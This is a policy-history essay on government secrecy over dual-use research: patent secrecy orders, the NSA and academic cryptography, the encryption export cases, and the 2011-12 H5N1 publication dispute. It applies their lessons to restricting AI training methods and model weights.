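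Congress has not adopted the second or the fourth of these. The law still depends on the agency head's opinion, and the commissioner still has to obey. In about 2012 the USPTO asked for comments on expanding secrecy orders to protect "economic security", an idea from the House of Representatives. Companies and lawyers' groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system. The Act still mentions only national security.

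### An untested prior restraint

When the committee reported, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and prosecutors had never charged anyone with breaking one. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) later noted that John Doe orders might be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but that nobody seemed to have brought one.

A John Doe order looks like a plain case of prior restraint, and no judge has to approve it. The government could argue that the inventor chose to apply for a patent and must accept the conditions, but this argument is less convincing because inventors cannot escape the order by giving up the patent.

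Nestor thinks that secrecy orders on private inventions may well be unconstitutional, but that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to rule that they are. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court. It can also lift the order, after which the inventor may no longer have standing to sue. Nestor would let inventors challenge an order after it ends and give courts better ways to hear a case while the order is still in force.

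The Act has therefore survived for 75 years partly because it affects so few private inventors and the government can back down when one objects. Its survival is weak evidence that courts would accept a similar power over AI papers, which would affect many more people, some with well-funded employers.

### The Second World War as an experiment

Economists have used secrecy orders to measure what happens when a government withholds inventions. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the largest case, the orders the USPTO issued during the Second World War. It issued about 11,200, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the height of the war, it made more than half of new applications secret in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders.

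Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in archives, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would have been misleading. But most orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore looked at how the gap between secret and ordinary patents in the same field changed with the year of filing. As a further check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

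To measure follow-on invention, he counted how often later patents cited each one. The length of secrecy made no clear difference across all patent holders, but it did for those outside the government's wartime research programme. Relative to comparable open patents, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. He found no such pattern among patents that officials had left open, or among government contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret inventions with other suppliers.

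The shortfall was mostly in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Inventors seem to have missed a round of improvements without permanently losing the original ideas. The USPTO only began printing citations in 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing from the data, but Gross got similar results by tracing new technical words from one patent to the next.

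Firms with a high share of secret applications also became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mainly from small firms and those without government research contracts. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms, which would probably find it easier to switch to trade secrets, changed less.

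To measure commercial use, he searched five catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. The difference had disappeared by 1949. The evidence covers only one company, though that company had the most secrecy orders.

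### Did wartime secrecy keep technology from rivals?

Gross concludes that the policy worked. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", were no more common than other new words until 1945. Their use then jumped in other patents and in the millions of books that Google has scanned.

This shows that the public did not read about these inventions, but it does not show that Germany and Japan were unaware of them. The history of radar suggests that an enemy can know much more than the public. The House Committee on Government Operations recounts that several countries developed radar independently, and that by May 1943 German engineers had rebuilt and analysed a captured British set. Two months later President Franklin Roosevelt ordered government agencies to suppress all information about radar, after which American readers learned less about it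 than the German air force already knew.

Roosevelt's order also makes it hard to tell how much of the silence the patent office caused. The Army told its contractors not to mention radar even in advertisements, so the word would probably have been rare in print even without secrecy orders. Gross's comparison with the patents that officials left open does not solve this problem, because the inventions that officials made secret were also the most likely to fall under other wartime rules.

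### Secrecy orders in peacetime

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied the 1951 Act. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under a secrecy order. Because nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, they examined the earlier public patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched 1,313 of these earlier patents with 3,176 others whose successors had stayed public. The two groups were in the same technical classes, came from the same years and had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order.

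After that date, the patents with a secret successor attracted about 40 per cent fewer follow-on inventions than the others. The orders lasted only 4.1 years on average, but the gap persisted after they ended. It was similar among firms outside the defence industry, which makes it less likely that defence contractors caused the gap by moving their later work into classified programmes.

This effect is much larger than the one Gross found, but De Rassenfosse and colleagues compare secrecy with openness, while Gross compares long secrecy with short. Matching cannot account for everything the officials knew. If they chose inventions in fields that the military was about to take over, civilian work there might have slowed even without the orders. The sample also contains only orders that the government eventually lifted, so the most sensitive inventions are probably missing.

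Both studies suggest that classifying AI methods would slow research by people who lost access to them. If the leading laboratories had clearances and could keep sharing methods with each other, Gross's results on contractors suggest that the slowdown would mostly affect universities and small companies.

But neither study shows whether the benefits of classifying AI research would outweigh this loss. Both count every follow-on invention that secrecy prevents as a loss, even though the purpose of classifying a dangerous AI method would be to stop rogue actors from building on it. Citation counts don't distinguish harmful inventions from beneficial ones, and neither study measures attacks that secrecy prevented. If others soon rediscovered a classified AI method, secrecy would suppress less follow-on invention than these figures imply, but it would also provide less protection.

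### Why the Act misses most AI research

A secrecy order requires a patent application, and most important AI results are published or kept inside a company without first appearing in one, so the USPTO's screeners would not see them. Academic researchers usually post a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal, often with the code. Companies keep many of their methods as trade secrets, which the law protects only while the owner takes reasonable care to hide them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code.

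The government has known about this gap since at least 1978. That year, after an outcry over a secrecy order on a professor's cipher device, the director of the National Security Agency said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if the professor had published in academic journals instead.

AI researchers who do want a patent can still publish first, because American law lets inventors apply for a limited period after publication. A secrecy order issued after publication has little left to protect. Nestor argues that a patent reform which took effect in 2013 widened this opening, especially for disclosures abroad, and proposes narrowing it again for inventions that receive secrecy orders. That might deter a company that needs the patent from publishing first, but not a rogue actor or a researcher who only wants credit.

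Timing would be a problem even if every AI researcher applied for a patent before publishing. In early 1980, the USPTO had a backlog of 64 working days in screening new applications for secrets. Patent applicants can often tolerate such a delay because their filing date protects their claim. AI researchers who waited three months might find that someone else had posted the same result.

Congress could let an agency issue secrecy orders on any AI research, not only on patent applications. The agency would then need another way to see the work before publication. Inventors disclose their secrets to the USPTO because they want patents, but AI researchers who post preprints want nothing comparable from the government. The agency would have to offer them something valuable, such as computing time, or force them to submit their papers, which would be a prior restraint on everyone in the field.

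## The National Security Agency and academic cryptography, 1975 to 1999

In the early 1980s American cryptographers began sending papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review before publication, although no law required it. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the United States' own. When universities took up cryptography in the 1970s, the agency tried to control the research through claims of authority, secrecy orders and a proposed law before it asked for voluntary review.

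### How cryptography reached the universities

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of digits, and a reader needs the right key to unscramble it. Until the 1970s the sender and the reader had to share one secret key, so someone had to deliver it in advance. An army could deliver keys by courier, but a bank with a million customers could not.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this problem, public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one of two related keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very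 large number. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford Magazine*.

The NSA first tried to gain influence over the funding of academic cryptography, much of which depended on grants from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to foundation staff that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the foundation had already checked and learned that no such directive covered research. The officials remarked that they "would have to get a law passed".

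The foundation agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, which gave the agency little warning of threatening research. The NSA's reviewers had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his wording was too general for them to spot the threat. Officials who screened AI research at the proposal stage would often face the same problem, because researchers rarely know what they will find.

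### The 1977 letter about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a licence to export weapons or technical information about them. He wrote that the society and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

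Cipher machines were on the government's list of munitions. An author cannot keep foreigners from reading a published paper, so under Meyer's reading of the rules, publication would have counted as exporting arms.

Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, and they would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but could not promise that a court would agree. Hellman recalls the lawyer adding that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you". On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

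A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. But according to the NSA's declassified history, the agency "hunted diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public, and Meyer's idea was one of several it was considering.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The office thought compulsory prepublication review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Officials did not disclose the opinion, which the House committee made public in 1980.

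The State Department then clarified that scientists did not need approval to publish in the United States. However, algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" were still controlled technical data, and disclosing such data to foreign nationals required approval, even in an informal discussion. An author might therefore have needed a licence to explain an algorithm to a foreign colleague before publishing it.

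### The secrecy orders on two cipher devices

In 1978 the NSA also had the patent office impose secrecy orders on two private inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell cheaply. Newspapers reported both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

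Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in July 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He said he had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security".

Inman had by then introduced a higher-level review of such requests, and the agency made far fewer of them. By 1980 it had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. But Nicolai's order had gone through the new procedure, and the agency still dropped it within months. Better review can catch a clerical mistake, but it helps less when experts disagree about how dangerous something is.

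### Inman's call for controls

In January 1979 Inman gave what he called an unprecedented public address on the subject. He feared that foreign governments would learn from published research how to build ciphers the NSA could not break, or learn that their existing ciphers were weak. He also feared that civilian researchers might rediscover and publish the principles behind American ciphers. Wallerstein explains that this last worry was serious because the NSA was designing equipment to stay in use until 2030, and some machines then in service dated from shortly after the Second World War.

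Inman wanted a power like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, but with limits. He proposed that restrictions cover only a "central core" of critical information, under rules as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would bear the burden of proof and need approval from a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets. It would also promptly compensate anyone who lost money as a result. These terms are much more favourable to researchers than the Invention Secrecy Act and would settle several questions that Mark and Scher leave open.

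Inman's bill was "dead on arrival", according to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Congress wanted to free American companies from military restrictions on trade, and President Jimmy Carter's administration was protective of academic freedom. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

### Voluntary review of papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response to Inman's request for a dialogue. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The academic members did not get security clearances, so the NSA asked them to accept on faith that publication could endanger the country.

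The House committee repeated a story from the Pentagon Papers case that gives some reason for caution about such requests. In 1971 a courier brought a judge a sealed message from the NSA's director, containing a decoded North Vietnamese naval order. Government lawyers said that American servicemen would die if newspapers printed it. George Wilson, a *Washington Post* reporter who had got into the room, found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings. Nobody would have caught the error if only officials had been present, though the story does not show that the agency was wrong about ciphers.

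The study group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because members could not assess the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial, which worked as follows:

1. The author sent a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returned it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explained them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
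4. The author and the journal decided whether to comply.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached a solution that satisfied everyone. It is hard to tell how much danger these reviews averted, since an author with an alarming result was free not to submit it.

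The procedure was at least an improvement on earlier practice. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee that the NSA had caused three articles to be withheld in the journal's first three years. One was his own long paper on how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had asked the agency to reply in about two weeks. After three months an official telephoned and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply but wanted "a decent reason".

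The NSA was not entirely happy with the new system either. It worried about a "blockbuster" paper, one so far ahead of existing knowledge that a single publication would do serious damage. It also disliked simultaneous submission, which gave a journal the manuscript before the security review had ended.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had lasted about ten years. *Stopping Science* (Banisar 1999), a critical history by a privacy lawyer, says that by the end of the 1990s almost no cryptographers sent in their papers except those with ties to the NSA.

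Wallerstein recognized in 1982 that the model might not transfer to other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was also an expert reviewer. Inman testified in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea outside researchers had produced, usually some years earlier. AI research, by contrast, involves tens of thousands of people, and its leading methods come from companies, so a government reviewer would often first learn of a method from the manuscript.

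### The Corson panel and Directive 189

The dispute spread beyond cryptography as officials became alarmed that the Soviet Union was buying and stealing Western technology. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that the overlap between technology and national security "inevitably produces tension". Corson later quoted the speech.

Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired a panel of the National Academies on the question that year. Its members included a former director of the National Science Foundation and a former under secretary of energy. They concluded that open university research had contributed little to the Soviet gains, and that the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead than if it tried to hide its science. They wanted no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all four of these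 tests:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short time between basic science and application;
- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If a technology passed all four tests, the panel thought the government could ask to see manuscripts from research it had paid for, but the university should keep the right to publish. AI training methods easily pass the first test and probably pass the second. Whether they pass the third, with a present-day rival in place of the Soviet Union, would depend on the method. Most would fail the fourth, because Chinese companies and universities develop and publish their own methods.

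A 1984 directive from President Ronald Reagan's administration, however, extended protection to "sensitive, but unclassified" information, and officials visited companies that held such material in commercial databases. Banisar writes that the owner of LEXIS/NEXIS, a large database, removed all the technical data it had obtained from a government information service. In 1987 Congress passed a law returning responsibility for the security of unclassified government computers to a civilian agency.

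For science, however, Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories. The directive defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary work. If national security requires control over such research, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as a statute provides. They are supposed to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award the money.

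In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to review research security amid concern about undisclosed ties between American researchers and China. JASON recommended reaffirming the directive. It also advised against using new categories of controlled but unclassified information to restrict areas of fundamental research, and proposed treating a failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity.

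The directive was still in place in 2025, forty years after Reagan signed it, but it protects AI research less than its reputation suggests. A president can revoke it without Congress. It does not cover companies' proprietary research, such as the code-breaking work that AI companies reportedly paused in 2026 at the NSA's request. It also expressly allows classification, so a law like the one Mark and Scher describe would be consistent with it. An informal request that a university withhold unclassified results would be harder to reconcile with it.

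### Encryption as a munition

Directive 189 left encryption software on the munitions list, which became a problem for ordinary companies in the 1990s. The government generally let them export mass-market software only with short keys, often 40 bits long, so many American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, but a 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all.

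The NSA defended the rules in written answers to a reporter, which *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduced in full. It said it approved over 90 per cent of the cryptographic products that the State Department referred to it for export licences, and knew of no case in which the rules had stopped an American firm from making or using encryption at home. But the approval rate leaves out products that companies had weakened in advance or never tried to export.

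Officials also continued to apply the rules to science. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes restrictions on academic research at open meetings in the United States, on the theory that a foreigner in the audience might take the information abroad. Congress had requested the report from a panel of 20 academics, lawyers and entrepreneurs, and Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* notes that the panel called for looser export controls.

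In 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed a technical compromise, the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted calls while government agencies held spare keys. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system and that the administration eventually dropped it.

In late 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Most strong products still needed an export licence. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption, whatever its strength, after a technical review. It also let people post encryption source code openly on the internet if they notified the government.

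### What *Bernstein* held

These changes came partly because the government was losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In the early 1990s the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper without one, which left only the code in dispute.

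In 1996 a federal trial judge in San Francisco, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After the Commerce Department took over the rules, she reached the same conclusion about the department's version. In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her, two to one.

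The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other, and held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code used in that way. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no proper review by a judge. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, as the slogan "code is speech" implies, or that every licensing system would fail. It left open how to treat object code, the translated version that a computer runs.

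No court has to follow even this limited holding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The new export rules came out before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Her earlier rulings, like Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case, bind no other court.

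*Junger v. Daley* has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but required a licence for the same kind of code in electronic form. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

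But the Sixth Circuit left the export rules in place. It told the trial court to reconsider the case under the new regulations, using an intermediate test that is less demanding than strict scrutiny. The government must show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges added that national security can sometimes outweigh the right to speak.

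The intermediate test can allow a ban on publishing a program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post it. The judges reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did when run, not at what it told a reader.

### Training methods and model weights

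A paper that explains a training method in words and equations has the strongest legal protection. The State Department gave up its claim to Bernstein's paper without a ruling, and neither *Junger* nor *Corley* supports regulating an explanation as if it were a working device. Today's export rules also exempt most technology and software published without restrictions, so they would not stop a researcher from posting a method online.

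Code that carries out the method has less secure legal protection. A researcher in Ohio could rely on *Junger*, but the government would answer that anyone with enough chips can run the code and get a dangerous model. That argument is more convincing the more the code does by itself. The Commerce Department concluded around 1980 that publication alone was a poor way to transfer technology, because readers usually need help from people who already know how to use it. Davida told Congress that same year that computer science was different, since cheap processors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines "overnight". A complete training program is much closer to Davida's description, although its user still needs a great deal of equipment.

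The reasoning in *Bernstein* fits model weights poorly, because people do not write weights to explain ideas to each other. Weights resemble object code, which the panel did not rule on. A developer could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can examine and modify them, which is a way of sharing research. A judge might accept this and still apply *Corley*, because most people who download weights want to run the model.

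In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted weights that were already public. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The exemption avoided a court fight over open-weight models, but it also let developers escape the licence requirement by publishing their weights.

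A law on AI research would have to avoid the defects that the *Bernstein* panel found, even though the opinion has no legal force. Inman's plan for judicial approval would have dealt with one of them. A system that let an agency hold a paper indefinitely, under a standard as loose as "sensitive", would repeat the other two.

### What open cryptography gained and cost

Open research had clear benefits. RSA came to protect most encrypted internet traffic, and the NSA itself adopted the technique to exchange keys in its secure telephones. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that civilians needed strong cryptography for purposes ranging from transferring money to protecting trade secrets. Governments had not been preparing to supply it. When Inman visited universities in California, he learned that researchers were working on the security of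 commercial computers, a problem his agency had not yet noticed.

In the 1970s the NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and government offices, but it also had its own interests to protect. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, which left 1/256 as many possible keys as the original design. In 1998 a digital rights group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

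The harm from publication is much harder to judge because the evidence is secret. Inman testified in 1980 that a congressional committee had seen documented cases in which publication led to the loss of vital information, but he could not describe them. Hellman replied that other countries could build secure ciphers anyway. He cited an estimate by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, that the NSA could read only 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted. That was an outsider's guess, and the 4 per cent could still include some very important messages.

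In 2014 Inman, who had asked for the controls, said that the damage had been less than he had feared. Strong ciphers were available, but few people outside governments used them: "You had a supply but no demand for it". He also said that he would now want researchers to get strong ciphers into use quickly, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak security causes.

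But the NSA may have partly caused the slow uptake itself. Banisar, who strongly opposed the agency's policies, believes they delayed the widespread use of encryption by more than twenty years. If he is right, the NSA kept access to many foreign messages because export controls and weak standards slowed the spread of encryption, and its small losses do not prove that openness was harmless. The delay also left businesses and private citizens exposed to criminals and foreign spies.

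Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right. He seems to have been right about commercial security, but a researcher who could become famous for a discovery is not a neutral judge of whether to publish it.

The case for openness was unusually strong in cryptography, because a better cipher protects everyone who installs it. Publishing an attack on a cipher is riskier, but users can respond by replacing the cipher. A cheaper method of training AI models has no such built-in remedy. Defenders can use the method too, but they would have to build something with it before a rogue actor did.

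## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu because terrorists might use them. No official had classified the work, and the journals were free to refuse. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Both papers appeared in full within about six months. The government has since tried to control such research mainly by choosing which studies to fund.

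### The experiments and the first vote

H5N1 is a flu virus that devastates bird populations and occasionally infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, each led a team that altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the US government's medical research, paid for both studies.

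Fouchier announced his result at a conference before any journal had published it. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and alarming headlines followed.

Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only give advice, to review the manuscripts. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, mainly because it judged that the risk of misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds. The board worried less about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

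The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, so it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details another laboratory would need to reproduce the experiments.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day moratorium on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They later extended it, and it lasted a year in total. The moratorium gave governments time to think about new experiments, but the two manuscripts already existed.

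### Why nobody could limit the details to approved scientists

NIH promised a system that would give the full papers to scientists with a legitimate need for them, such as those tracking the virus in countries where it was common. By late March the government still had no such system. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said officials had worked hard on one but run into all kinds of difficulties. The board called the need for it "critical" and said many of the obstacles were legal, without listing them.

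Classification would have been the usual way to bind readers to secrecy, but many of the people who most needed the details worked for foreign laboratories and health ministries and had no American clearance. If the details stayed unclassified, little except a promise would have stopped recipients from passing them on, and an agency that held them might have had to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Export rules exempt research that anyone can read, so withholding the methods could have required officials to get a licence for each foreign recipient.

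There was also a diplomatic problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) feared that the research could undermine an agreement it had reached earlier in 2011 (statement reprinted in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012). Under that agreement, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and get better access to vaccines and other benefits in return. A country that had shared samples would have had good reason to object if the United States decided who could read the results.

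The WHO held a meeting of 22 experts in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They favoured extending the moratorium and publishing both papers in full later, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The group was not neutral, since it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them. Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, told CIDRAP that he was disappointed by the group's opposition to publishing redacted versions soon.

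An AI agency that wanted to share a dangerous training method with trusted laboratories would face many of the same difficulties. It could probably clear the staff of a few American companies, but it would struggle to include foreign researchers who work on defences.

### How the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts, and members heard unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, once he had clarified some scientific points.

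The board said it would support open publication unless the information could be "directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk" or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The first condition is close to Justice Stewart's test for prior restraints, although the board only gave advice and no court had required such a strict standard.

The two sides disagreed mostly about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the altered virus seemed as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. All 18 voting members had access to the manuscript and could question its author. A panel judging an AI method would probably be at least as divided, since it might have no finished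 model to examine.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that the meeting had been slanted towards publication and had "kicked the can down the road" on the larger policy questions. NIH replied that it had planned the agenda carefully to get the most rigorous review, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

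### What publication gave to disease surveillance and to attackers

One of the majority's main reasons for supporting publication was that it would improve surveillance. If laboratories knew which mutations mattered, they could look for them in viruses from birds, pigs and people, and health officials could choose better strains for vaccine stockpiles. Kawaoka said in CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* that his team had shown how few changes one protein in the circulating viruses needed to support airborne spread in ferrets. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

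The six dissenters doubted that the benefits would arrive soon. They argued that a virus in nature might evolve differently from the one in the laboratory, and that people watching for the published mutations might miss more important ones. They added that surveillance at the time was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

The dissenters seem to have had the stronger argument here. The papers help surveillance only if wild viruses evolve in a similar way, but an attacker could use the published mutations even if they would never arise naturally.

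Even with the papers redacted, a skilled laboratory could have tried to repeat the work, because Fouchier's announcement had already revealed that the experiment could succeed, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Leaving out the methods would have slowed it down, and would have done more to stop less skilled groups. Nobody is known to have used either paper in an attack, but few groups have both the ability to make such a virus and a reason to release something that could kill their own supporters.

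### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European export rules cover listed pathogens and the technology for producing them, including written instructions. Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to a journal in the United States would export such instructions. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the officials did not accept that either exemption applied. The public-domain exemption was little use to an author, who could not make a method public without first sending it to a publisher.

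CIDRAP reported on 17 April that Fouchier planned to defy the law and publish. He then applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it within days. His employer still went to court to challenge the licence requirement. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had needed the licence, and in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had.

The Dutch government could therefore have blocked a paper that the American government had funded but could only ask journals to edit. American officials would have had trouble using export law in the same way. In 1978 the Justice Department had concluded that it was unconstitutional to use arms export rules as a prior restraint on private cryptographers.

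### From the manuscript to the grant

The board's advice in March 2012 was to deal with such research long before anyone had a manuscript to publish. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm, on the day the board's meeting began, as Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reported. Several more policies followed:

| Date | Measure | Research it covered |
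|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven effects |
| February 2013 | Health department framework | Work expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals |
| October 2014 | Funding pause, after accidents at government laboratories | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
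| December 2017 | Health department framework that ended its pause | Work expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Both dual-use research and pandemic pathogens |

All of these applied only to federally funded research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the executive branch cannot control private research without authority from Congress. In 2022 Congress told the White House science office to set a common policy for pandemic pathogens, but again only for federally funded work.

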